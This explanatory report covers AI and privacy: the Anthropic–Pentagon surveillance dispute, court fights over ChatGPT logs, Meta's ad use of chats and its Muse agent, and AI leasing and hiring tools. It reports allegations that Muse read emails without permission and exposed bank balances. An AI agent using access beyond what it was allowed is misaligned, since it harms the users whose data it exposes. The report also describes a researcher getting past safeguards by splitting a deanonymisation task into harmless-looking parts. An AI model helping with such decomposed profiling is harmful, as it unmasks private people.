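### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A disagreement between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense over AI surveillance ended in court. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for the public. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the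 department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic argued that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" and that existing law had not anticipated the change. The experiments on forum users suggest what it may have meant. Every post was public, but until recently nobody could cheaply turn thousands of people's posts into named profiles. If the law permits each step, a promise to stay within the law may not prevent this profiling. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company based the limits on its knowledge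 of the models and was not questioning the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The government replied that the law should set the limits and suppliers should not add their own. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other companies had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, objected that Anthropic had suggested the Pentagon call it in real time to ask for exceptions. He also claimed that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation.

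A Pentagon official said that the military issues only lawful orders, according to JURIST's *US District Judge blocks government ban on Anthropic AI* (2026). NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has also said it does not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon's position for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He argues that a military that relies on an AI system faces real uncertainty if the supplier keeps control over lawful uses of it.

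The government's stronger argument is about who should decide, since voters can remove the officials who write surveillance law but not Amodei. Its claim about sabotage is much weaker. Anthropic submitted unrebutted evidence that it can't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and by the summer the government had backed away from the claim.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk or invoke a law on essential goods to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Carrying out the first threat would have meant treating Anthropic as a danger to national security, even though the second assumed it was vital to national security. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced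 the label and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours later, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

### Conflicting rulings in August and September

The Pentagon applied the label under two different laws, so Anthropic brought two cases. Judge Lin decided the California case on 27 August. She ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of speech by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a chance to respond first. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns an adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system. The Pentagon's own conduct counted against it, because the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote "I think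 we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about their contract talks.

In the case about the second law, the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on 25 September and upheld the label by two votes to one. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under that law or the Constitution, since weighing the risks of new technology was part of his job. The rulings conflict partly because they concerned different laws, but the two courts also disagreed about whether the government had violated the Constitution.

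Both cases were about what the government may do to a company that refuses to help it use AI for mass surveillance of Americans, not whether American agencies may use AI that way. Even Judge Lin left the Pentagon free to buy from a supplier that places no limits on such use.

The government said it would appeal the August ruling (Stanciuc, 2026, *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case. It argues that the September ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse expects the court to grant it because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse,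 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Meanwhile, the September ruling and the label under the second law both stand.

### Contract terms, data purchases and bans

Anthropic's contract term would have been hard to enforce even if the Pentagon had accepted it. The company can't see what the military types into Claude. The military version records risk scores for users' requests, but Anthropic has no access to them, and the software can't block anything. Anthropic would probably have learned of a breach only if someone inside the government had disclosed it. The term would also have bound only Anthropic, and the Pentagon quickly found another supplier.

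A defence bill before Congress in July 2026 included language against labelling a US company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026). Such a rule would make it less risky for a company to refuse surveillance work, but it would not help the people under surveillance if a competitor agreed to do the work.

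A limit on the data agencies may buy would apply whichever model they used. US agencies have bought phone location records and other personal data from commercial brokers without the warrant they would generally need to demand similar records from a phone company. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act to ban such purchases, but it did not become law in that Congress. A ban would make it harder to link an online profile to someone's home or daily movements. It would not cover posts anyone can read for free, information a state already holds, such as the police records in the Uyghur travel proposal, or police requests for a company's chatbot records.

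To make public posts harder to collect in bulk, Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites limit how fast outsiders can download user data, detect automated copying and restrict large exports. These measures would most hinder an operation that needs millions of profiles, but would do little to protect one person whose posts a stalker could read in an afternoon. Publishing nothing is the only complete protection, and a forum could not operate that way.

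That leaves the companies that provide the models, which can ban users or train models to refuse. Refusals may have some effect. In the test on scientists, the agent gave no name in 22 of 33 cases, but the researchers do not separate refusals from failures to find a convincing match. In an earlier study of the same transcripts, another researcher got past the safeguards by splitting the job into harmless-looking tasks, and identified six of 24 scientists.

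Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers can reliably detect this kind of misuse, because the researchers' own system consists of tasks that look ordinary: summarizing someone's posts, comparing summaries, and choosing which of several people best fits a description. A recruiter might send much the same requests. Providers also can't monitor work done on a model that someone has downloaded, such as the one named in the Qianyue tool's code.

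## Who can see chatbot conversations: companies, advertisers, police and courts

A chatbot company can identify its users more easily than anyone can trace an unsigned forum post, which takes money and skill. Its users create accounts, sometimes pay by card, and then type in what worries them. The company can use those conversations for its own purposes, including advertising. Police and opponents in lawsuits can sometimes force the company to hand over the conversations.

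### Where a conversation goes

Suppose a woman in Ohio asks ChatGPT whether an unpaid tax bill could affect her visa, then deletes the chat the next day. Her question goes to OpenAI's computers, where the model runs, and OpenAI stores it with the answer. An account setting controls whether the company may also use the chat to improve ChatGPT. When she deletes the chat, it disappears from her account immediately. OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has a legal or security reason to keep it, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025).

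If a user never deletes a conversation, the record may last for years. OpenAI compresses its logs for long-term storage, and can then search them by details such as the date but not by what people wrote. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) said it would have to decompress billions of conversations to find every one that mentions the *New York Times*.

Some business customers have stronger protection. Under a "zero data retention" agreement, OpenAI never stores what the customer's software sends to the model or receives from it. The business may still keep its own copy, so someone who talks to a bank's chatbot depends on the bank's rules as well as the model provider's.

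OpenAI (2026) requires US authorities to get a search warrant or an equivalent order before it discloses the text of chats, so investigators must first show a judge probable cause. For other account information, it accepts a subpoena, a formal demand for records that often needs no judge's approval. In an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury, it may disclose data without any legal order. Users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland get their service from OpenAI's Irish company, which requires an order under Irish law.

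The records may also change hands if the company fails. In October 2026, 40 attorneys general asked the court handling the bankruptcy of Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, to protect children and consumers in any sale, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026). Their concerns included the company's handling of sensitive consumer information, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office's *AG Brown seeks consumer protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*.

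| Who | What they can get | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| The company that runs the chatbot | Stored chats | Its own policies, users' settings and privacy law |
| Advertisers on Meta's apps | Adverts aimed with the help of chats, though not the chats themselves | Meta's policies and privacy law |
| US police | Chats with a warrant, account details with a subpoena | A judge's approval for warrants, except in emergencies |
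| Opponents in a lawsuit | Chats that a judge finds relevant | The judge's weighing of privacy, and a confidentiality order |
| A buyer of the company | Any records included in the sale | Consumer law and, in a bankruptcy, the court |

### The order to keep deleted chats

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in 2023 for training language models on its articles without permission, and other publishers and authors brought similar cases. The newspapers also claim that ChatGPT reproduces their work, so its past answers could be evidence.

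On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the chat logs it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted themselves and data that privacy laws gave them a right to erase. According to Maatman, Donoho and Ryan in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, the judge reasoned that evidence might otherwise disappear and that it was too early to decide whether the burden was proportionate.

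OpenAI objected to the district judge, Sidney Stein, who left the order in place in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Stein thought it a "permissible inference" that some people would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. If they did, the surviving logs would understate the amount of copying. But the woman in Ohio has a reason to delete her chat too, and the order preserved everyone's deleted chats even though very few may have been deleted because of copyright infringement.

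OpenAI complained that the order broke its privacy commitments to users. The company put the logs in a separate store that only a small legal and security team could open. The order covered free and paid personal accounts, but not the versions of ChatGPT sold to large organisations and universities, or customers with zero data retention, whose conversations OpenAI had never stored.

OpenAI and the publishers eventually negotiated an end to the preservation order. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) let OpenAI resume normal deletion from 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to preserve future logs from accounts linked to dozens of websites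 that the publishers had named. A chat deleted in Ohio in July 2025 could therefore be kept longer than one deleted in Berlin on the same day.

### Twenty million chats for the publishers

The publishers also wanted to read some of ChatGPT's conversations. They first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion, later asked the court for 120 million, and settled for 20 million consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024. The two sides then disagreed over whether OpenAI had to hand over the whole sample or only the relevant chats. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over all 20 million after removing identifying details, and Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026.

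OpenAI's best argument was that very few of the chats were relevant. The publishers estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations had anything to do with their articles, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. OpenAI offered to find these by searching for key terms and for strings of words that matched the articles. It would use software to sort the rest by type and report how people used ChatGPT, without showing anyone the text.

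OpenAI also argued that a chat with the names removed could still be private. Its clean-up process took out names, contact details and identifying numbers, but was not designed to remove medical details, finances or confidential computer code. Such details can also reveal who someone is. The company pointed out that in 2006 AOL published the supposedly anonymous searches of 650,000 people, and two *New York Times* reporters identified one of them. Language models have since made this much easier to do. However, AOL had released its data to the public. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) acknowledges that only the newspaper's outside lawyers and their technical consultants would see the ChatGPT logs. They could not make the logs public.

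The judges thought even chats without newspaper text were relevant. OpenAI's defence relies on fair use, a US doctrine that allows some copying without permission, and the company argues in part that people mostly use ChatGPT for purposes unrelated to the plaintiffs' work. The publishers wanted to examine the evidence for that claim themselves. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) points out that when one side controls the search tools, the other may be unable to check whether the results are complete.

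Wang and Stein considered users' privacy sufficiently protected because OpenAI would remove identifying details, a court order kept the material confidential, and the sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI holds. The last reason is weak because leaving out billions of other chats does not protect the people whose chats are in the sample. Stein also held that no rule required the court to choose the least intrusive method.

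OpenAI had relied on a 2010 appeals ruling that a judge went too far by ordering the disclosure of thousands of wiretapped conversations without first limiting them to relevant ones. Stein replied that those were secret and possibly illegal recordings, whereas ChatGPT's users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily. That difference is real, but someone who asked ChatGPT about a visa in 2023 was not choosing to tell a newspaper's lawyers. OpenAI also complained of a double standard, because Wang had refused to make the *Times* hand over its own staff's chats with OpenAI's models. The newspaper had claimed that those chats were covered by reporters' privilege, which protects journalists' confidential work. Most of the people whose chats were in the sample were not involved in the case and had no chance to object.

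In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. They date from before the company installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The order, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026), required the two sides to agree on how to remove identifying details from these logs too.

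### A warrant for one ChatGPT user

In October 2025, *Forbes* reported the first known federal search warrant for a ChatGPT user's data from OpenAI, though there may have been others under seal. According to Pfefferkorn's *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, the warrant came about after an undercover agent from Homeland Security Investigations, a US federal agency, chatted with the administrator of several hidden websites that carried child sexual abuse material. The administrator mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and answers.

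The government asked OpenAI to find the account behind those exchanges and provide the user's name, address, payment data and other conversations. OpenAI apparently sent back a spreadsheet, and the government has since arrested a suspect. The spreadsheet's contents are not public, so it is unclear whether the data led investigators to the suspect or confirmed what they already knew.

Civil liberties lawyers saw the case as a possible step towards "reverse" warrants. Police use an ordinary warrant to seek evidence about a suspect, but with a reverse warrant they start with a place or a phrase and seek the identity of everyone who went there or typed it. They have obtained many such warrants for Google searches and location records. A list of people who searched for the address of a burnt house may include the arsonist, but also party guests, a taxi driver and someone delivering pizza.

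The ChatGPT warrant also sought to identify a person from their words. Pfefferkorn considers it properly drawn because it concerned one user, whom the agents already had good reason to suspect, and because the exchanges were so distinctive that they were very unlikely to match the wrong account. A demand to identify everyone who had asked ChatGPT how to get abortion pills would be very different, because nearly all of those people would be under no individual suspicion.

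OpenAI would probably resist such a demand, because its policy on government requests says they must contain enough information to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". But the policy does not mention reverse warrants, and if a judge approved one, OpenAI would have to comply or challenge it in court. The compressed storage might make a search by wording slow, though the 2025 case suggests that OpenAI can find at least some accounts that way. OpenAI also promises to tell users before it discloses their data unless the law forbids it, so a user can't object in time if a court imposes a gag order.

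OpenAI received 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024, about twice as many as in the first half. These figures are old, and Pfefferkorn expected the number to keep rising. Seventy-one requests is a small number for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but one reverse warrant could cover thousands of accounts, so the count doesn't reliably show how many people are affected. The digital rights group EFF wants AI companies to regularly publish the number of legal demands they receive, with bulk orders counted separately.

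### Meta's adverts and outside data

A company that sells advertising can use conversations it already holds without a warrant or subpoena. Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's chats with its AI to help choose the adverts they see on its apps. Someone who asks Meta AI about hiking trails may later see an advert for boots on Instagram. The bootmaker doesn't have to read the conversation, because Meta decides who sees the advert.

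Other businesses tell Meta what people do on their websites and apps, and Meta had been using this information to target adverts. In June 2026 the company announced that it would also use it to personalise people's feeds and its chatbot's answers. *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the change would take effect from July, starting in the United States and several other countries. If someone had been looking at cots in an online shop, Meta AI could take that into account when the same person asked about holidays.

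Users can switch this personalisation off, but other businesses can still send Meta the data, and Meta can still use it to improve its services, which Gangwar takes to include training its AI. Meta says the change involves no new data collection. That may be true, but the change still alters the information available to the chatbot. People can decide what to tell a chatbot, but they may not remember everything they looked at in other companies' shops and apps.

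### The promises made for Muse

Meta made much stronger promises about Muse, the personal assistant it launched in September 2026. Muse can manage email, browse the web and shop for its users, so it needs access to more of their personal information than a chatbot that only answers questions. In an August manifesto, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised a "fully private mode" in which even Meta could not see a user's information or give anyone else access to it. He also plans for Muse to make money from small transaction fees, so it would not provide the same data for targeted adverts as Meta's other services.

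Three weeks after the launch, Fried (2026) compared these promises with the product in *Meta needs you to believe it cares about privacy*. Muse gave each customer a separate virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on a company's servers, but the option to lock Meta out of it was still "soon-to-be-available". Meta could use people's interactions with Muse to train its models unless they turned this off. Some of the protections did not apply to people who used Meta AI through Facebook or Instagram.

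*Meta's Muse AI collects private user data* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes pages that Muse apparently creates about its users' contacts. A private mode might keep Meta's staff from seeing these pages, but it would not stop Muse from creating them.

On 23 November Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, announced a multi-state investigation into Meta's AI agent, Muse. MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) describes his civil investigative demand, a formal request for documents that often comes before a decision on whether to sue. In it, Knudsen asks how Meta uses data from Muse, whether it profiles the people in users' lives, how minors use the assistant and how well its age checks work. He did not name the other states in the announcement.

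The investigation follows reports that Muse may read emails and text messages without permission and may have exposed details such as bank balances through shared chat links, according to 96.7 KISS FM's *Montana AG Knudsen Opens Multistate Probe Into Meta's Muse AI Over Privacy* (2026). These are allegations, and Meta has 30 days to respond to the demand. The investigators will consider whether Meta broke Montana's consumer protection laws, which are not specific to AI, by failing to keep its product secure.

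New York subpoenaed OpenAI for records on advertising, user data and the protection of minors as part of an investigation by several states, according to HNGN's *A coalition of state attorneys general is investigating OpenAI over ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI said it was cooperating.

### The case for access

Outsiders sometimes have good reasons to read chatbot records. Someone who runs a hidden website tries to stay anonymous, and a chatbot account with payment details may be one of the few ways to identify them. The crimes in the 2025 case were serious, and the warrant was for one user's records.

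Chat logs can also be necessary for a fair trial. Publishers can't show how often ChatGPT copied their articles without seeing its answers, and OpenAI holds those records. OpenAI, in turn, sought the newspaper's chat logs because it believes they would undermine the claim that its models harm journalism. People who sue a chatbot company over advice that injured them may depend on the company's copy of the conversation. If a rule meant to protect users let the company withhold that copy, it would help the company defeat them in court.

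### Storing less

The most direct safeguard is to store less data. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, said of OpenAI in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, "If they really cared about privacy, they wouldn't be collecting all this data." Google faced so many warrants for location records that it stopped storing Android users' location history on its own systems, so it no longer has that history to hand over.

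In the publishers' lawsuit against OpenAI, how well deleting a chat protects a user depends heavily on when they deleted it. A chat deleted in 2023 should be out of the publishers' reach, because OpenAI's 30-day deletion period would have ended long before the court told the company to stop deleting chats, but the 30-day rule did not protect chats deleted in June 2025. US police can also delay deletion, because OpenAI will preserve a user's data for 90 days at their request, and for another 90 if they ask again. Zero data retention avoids both problems, but OpenAI offers it to business customers, not to people with ordinary ChatGPT accounts.

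If a company stored no conversations, its chatbot could not remember a user's allergies or continue last week's maths lesson. The company would also find it harder to investigate misuse. OpenAI, for example, learned about the apparent Chinese surveillance projects by examining what people had asked ChatGPT to do.

### Encryption and private processing

Encryption can protect stored conversations from the company, but it is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a messaging app. A messaging company can carry scrambled text because only the users' phones need to decrypt it. A chatbot needs the unscrambled text to write an answer, and it usually runs on the company's computers.

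One way to keep conversations private is to run the model on the user's device, but this limits the model's size. Another is to run it in a sealed part of a server that the company's staff can't inspect. Meta has introduced "private processing" of this kind, starting with WhatsApp. Server processing lets people use a large model from a phone, but they have to trust that the seal works and that the company has described it honestly.

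OpenAI announced in November 2025 that it was developing client-side encryption, which would make chats inaccessible "to anyone else, even OpenAI". It also said that automated systems would look for safety problems and might pass the most serious cases, such as threats to someone's life, to a small team of human reviewers. These two plans are in tension. If software can pick out a conversation about a planned attack and send it to a reviewer, a government might demand that it pick out other subjects too. Without such software, however, the company could not detect the planned attack.

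These methods don't affect what the chatbot does with the information while it works for the user. An assistant protected this way could still compile pages about the user's relatives, or reveal a bank balance through a link the user shares.

### A privilege for conversations with AI

In June 2025, soon after the order to keep deleted chats, Sam Altman suggested that the law might need an "AI privilege", and that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. A legal privilege lets someone keep certain communications out of court even when they are relevant. It exists because people would otherwise be afraid to ask for help. Many people now ask chatbots medical and legal questions, often because they can't afford a professional, and they have the same reason to fear disclosure.

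The comparison is also weaker because lawyers and doctors have professional duties to the people they advise and can lose their licences for breaking them, whereas a chatbot company may use the same conversation to train its models or sell adverts. A privilege would apply in court but would not stop those uses. If lawmakers adopted one, they could require the company to give up such uses in return.

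The scope of an AI privilege would be difficult to settle. A privilege for every conversation would have covered the chats of the suspect in the child abuse case, along with many requests for recipes and computer code. A narrower one could protect only requests for medical or legal advice, but people move between subjects, and a person or a program would have to read the chats to sort them. Existing privileges also have exceptions, for example when a client uses a lawyer's advice to commit a crime, and an AI privilege would need similar ones.

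The effect of the privilege would also depend on who held it. If the user did, a family suing over a chatbot's advice could choose to reveal the conversation, but if the company did, OpenAI could use the privilege to withhold evidence of its own mistakes.

### Rules for police and for lawsuits

EFF argues that police already need a warrant to read chats, because the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects the content of private communications from unreasonable searches. OpenAI says it accepts this requirement. EFF also wants companies to fight bulk orders in court and give users advance notice of legal demands. Courts have begun to rule against some reverse warrants, but Pfefferkorn notes that many judges have approved them, and prosecutors may look for a judge who will. A law could allow searches by wording only when police already suspect the person who wrote the words. Such a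 law would have permitted the 2025 warrant and ruled out most of the demands that worry EFF.

The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, so it didn't protect ChatGPT's users from the publishers. In a lawsuit, the main protection is the judge, who decides whether the evidence is worth the intrusion. Courts could require a search for relevant chats before anyone hands over a whole sample. Because the publishers objected that OpenAI would control the search, an independent expert could run it and test the sorting software on the remaining chats. The expert would still have to read some private conversations, but by the publishers' estimate their lawyers would receive at most about 1,200 chats instead of 20 million.

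## Chatbots that screen tenants and job applicants

Landlords and employers use chatbots to talk to prospective tenants and job applicants. What someone tells the chatbot can count against them immediately, sometimes before any employee has seen their name. US discrimination law was written for human landlords and managers, but it also covers what they do through software.

### The leasing chatbot that refused vouchers

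Elizabeth Richardson wanted to rent an apartment at Northgate Crossing, a complex in a Chicago suburb. She had a Housing Choice Voucher (Section 8), a federal subsidy that pays part of the rent for people on low incomes and can be used for private housing. When she enquired on the website of the manager, Harbor Group Management, an AI leasing assistant told her that the company would not accept the voucher. Richardson felt "discouraged" and "devalued", according to the court complaint quoted in The Daily Northwestern's *Illinois housing management companies to settle with Open Communities*.

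She went to Open Communities, a fair housing group, which spent more than six months investigating about 100 of Harbor's properties. In *Fair Housing Lawsuit Challenges Discriminatory AI Tools Used by Local Housing Provider* (2023), the group reported finding the same blanket refusal in several states. In September 2023, Richardson and the group sued Harbor and PERQ, the Indianapolis company that supplied the chatbot.

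According to the plaintiffs, the chatbot was "preprogrammed" to detect that a renter had a voucher and reply that vouchers were not accepted, without assessing Richardson. People had chosen that policy, and an employee could have carried it out by reading from a script. But the chatbot gave the refusal at any hour and at many properties at once, with no leasing agent involved who might have questioned it.

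### Why refusing vouchers can be race discrimination

The federal Fair Housing Act prohibits discrimination based on race, sex, disability and several other characteristics, but not source of income, so the federal claim depended on race. Illinois has banned landlords from refusing vouchers since January 2023, according to The Real Deal's *Slew of brokerages, landlords, agents hit with discrimination complaints* (2025).

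It relied on disparate impact, which means that a rule is neutral on its face but falls harder on a legally protected group. Black people make up 78% of voucher holders in Illinois and 85% in the Chicago area, according to Open Communities. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people looking for apartments in the Chicago area, 200 are Black and 40 of the 1,000 have vouchers. If 85% of the voucher holders are Black, a chatbot that rejects vouchers turns away 34 of the 200 Black renters (17%) and six of the other 800 (less than 1%), even if it has no data on race.

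A difference like this does not prove discrimination by itself. Under the test that the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had adopted, the plaintiffs first had to show that the policy caused the unequal effect. Harbor could then argue that it needed the policy for a substantial and legitimate reason, such as avoiding the paperwork and inspections that come with vouchers. The plaintiffs could still win by showing that a less discriminatory policy would serve the same purpose. The chatbot's uniform answers were good evidence that a policy existed, and the figures on voucher holders were relevant to its effect. Dominic Voz, the group's director of fair housing, told The Daily Northwestern that the hardest part was convincing people that a seemingly neutral policy could count as race discrimination.

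### What Harbor and PERQ agreed to

The two sides settled in January 2024, before any court decided whether the plaintiffs were right. They signed a consent decree, which a court approves and can enforce. Harbor agreed not to reject voucher holders "based solely on their source of income", according to Evanston Now. For two years it also had to send Open Communities reports on voucher applications and denials in eight states. Open Communities (2024) adds that the group would review Harbor's policies and train its employees nationwide. The companies admitted no wrongdoing, and any payment is confidential.

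The word "solely" leaves some room for Harbor to turn voucher holders away. A landlord could accept vouchers but require every tenant to earn three times the full rent, which few voucher holders could do. The reports on denials might have exposed such a rule, but the two years of reporting should have ended in early 2026.

PERQ promised not to provide any client with a leasing chatbot that broke the Fair Housing Act by automatically refusing voucher holders. This promise may matter more than Harbor's, since it protects renters who deal with other landlords that use PERQ's software. Open Communities also agreed to help both companies write suitable answers to questions about vouchers.

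Human agents in the same area have refused vouchers too. Between 2022 and 2024, fair housing groups found more than 20 such cases at one Chicago agency, Fulton Grace Realty, according to a lawsuit described in Audacy's *Lawsuit*. In one, a pregnant woman said the agent stopped replying once she mentioned her voucher. Legal Aid Chicago's *Chicago real estate company settles discrimination lawsuit over housing vouchers* (2026) reports that the agency settled and will retrain more than 400 agents. A refusal like this is harder to recognize than the written one from Harbor's chatbot, because an agent who stops replying may just be busy.

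### A field experiment with AI interviewers

Employers have started to use AI to interview job applicants as well as to answer their questions. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports the largest test so far, run with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company that hires customer service staff in the Philippines for American and European firms. The researchers randomly assigned 67,056 real applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two.

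The AI phoned the applicants, said at the start that it was an AI, and followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. Applicants then took a test of their English and analytical skills. For every applicant, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test scores and decided whether to offer a job, so the experiment tested the use of AI to interview applicants but not to choose whom to hire.

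| Share of all applicants in the group | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

The AI group received 12% more offers, or about one extra offer per 100 applicants. Most of the firm's recruiters had expected the AI to conduct worse interviews. Its interviews covered an average of 6.8 topics, compared with 5.5 for human interviewers, who were much more likely to end an interview early because an applicant failed to meet some requirement. A later version of the paper, *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), found that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

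Of the applicants who had a choice, 78% picked the AI interviewer, perhaps because it could call them at any time. But in 5% of the AI interviews the applicant refused to keep talking to an AI, and another 7% had technical problems.

The researchers also surveyed applicants about discrimination. In the group with human interviewers, 5.98% said they had felt discriminated against because of their gender, compared with 3.30% in the AI group. The difference is encouraging, but only 14% of the applicants invited to take the survey completed it, and fewer than 100 across the two groups reported discrimination. Applicants could also report only the discrimination they noticed, and someone whom the software misheard and scored badly might never find out.

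A good average also cannot show that AI interviews are fair to a small group. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 had a way of speaking that the AI could not understand, and all of them failed because of it. That would be about 40 of the 40,103 people in the AI group. The group would lose about four of its 3,904 offers, far too few to notice in the overall result.

The firm supplied the data but had no say in the analysis, and the researchers had registered their plans in advance. After the study ended, Jabarian accepted an unpaid position as the firm's chief AI economist. According to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, he has cautioned that current voice AI probably suits structured jobs that attract many applicants.

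In a hiring experiment reported in *Better Together* (2025), only about a quarter of the people invited to a 30-to-40-minute AI interview finished it. If disabled people or parents of small children dropped out more often than others, the interview would have a disparate impact even before any answers were scored.

### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

Averages can hide applicants like the one described in a complaint from Colorado. D.K., a deaf Pawnee woman who speaks English with a deaf accent, had worked for the software company Intuit for several tax seasons and earned bonuses every year. In 2024 her manager encouraged her to apply for a promotion. Intuit sent her to a video interview on HireVue's platform, which plays recorded questions and records the applicant's answers. The platform is less conversational than the AI in the Philippines, but it also depends on turning speech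 into text.

According to the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), D.K. asked for a professional captioner so that she could follow the questions. Intuit replied that HireVue's software had subtitles, but when she started the interview there was no option to turn them on. She had to use her browser's automatic captions, which made more mistakes. Intuit rejected her, and six weeks later she received an email advising her to answer more concisely and "practice active listening".

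The complaint argues that the software probably misheard her too. HireVue can transcribe an applicant's speech, have a second AI system interpret the transcript, and score the result against the skills the employer wants. A transcription error carries through to the score. The complaint cites a study in which several speech recognition systems got half the words wrong on average for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. It also cites research that found more errors for speakers who were not white. D.K. had a similar problem earlier at Intuit, when software that checked whether she followed her phone script failed to recognise some of her words. Intuit moved her to text chats instead of fixing the problem.

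D.K. has not shown that software scored her interview, which is the weak point in her case. The complaint describes what HireVue's platform can do, and she inferred from the email's generic wording and return address that the feedback was automated. Her claim about captions does not depend on whether the scoring or feedback was automated. Employers must make reasonable adjustments for disabled applicants, so she would need to show that Intuit failed to provide one, not that the software disadvantaged deaf people as a group.

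The ACLU of Colorado filed the complaint in March 2025 with the state's civil rights agency and the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), according to HR Dive. Intuit denies the allegations and says it provides reasonable accommodations to all applicants, according to ASE's *When AI Discriminates Against Disabled Applicants*. No outcome was public by early December 2026.

### The federal retreat

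The federal government used to support disparate-impact claims over software. In an earlier case about a tenant-screening algorithm, the Justice Department told the court that the Fair Housing Act applies to screening companies. In April 2025, however, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. The EEOC then moved to close charges that rested only on that theory. According to *Managing New Fair Housing Risks Of AI Leasing Agents* (Rusovski, 2026), HUD has proposed to rescind its disparate-impact rule, and civil rights groups including the American Civil Liberties Union submitted objections in February 2026.

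Federal agencies can't abolish disparate impact claims. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows them, and Congress wrote them into employment law in 1991. Richardson and Open Communities brought their case without a federal agency, and others can do the same. But private enforcement depends partly on federal money, because HUD pays many fair housing groups to investigate.

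### Colorado repeals its law before it starts

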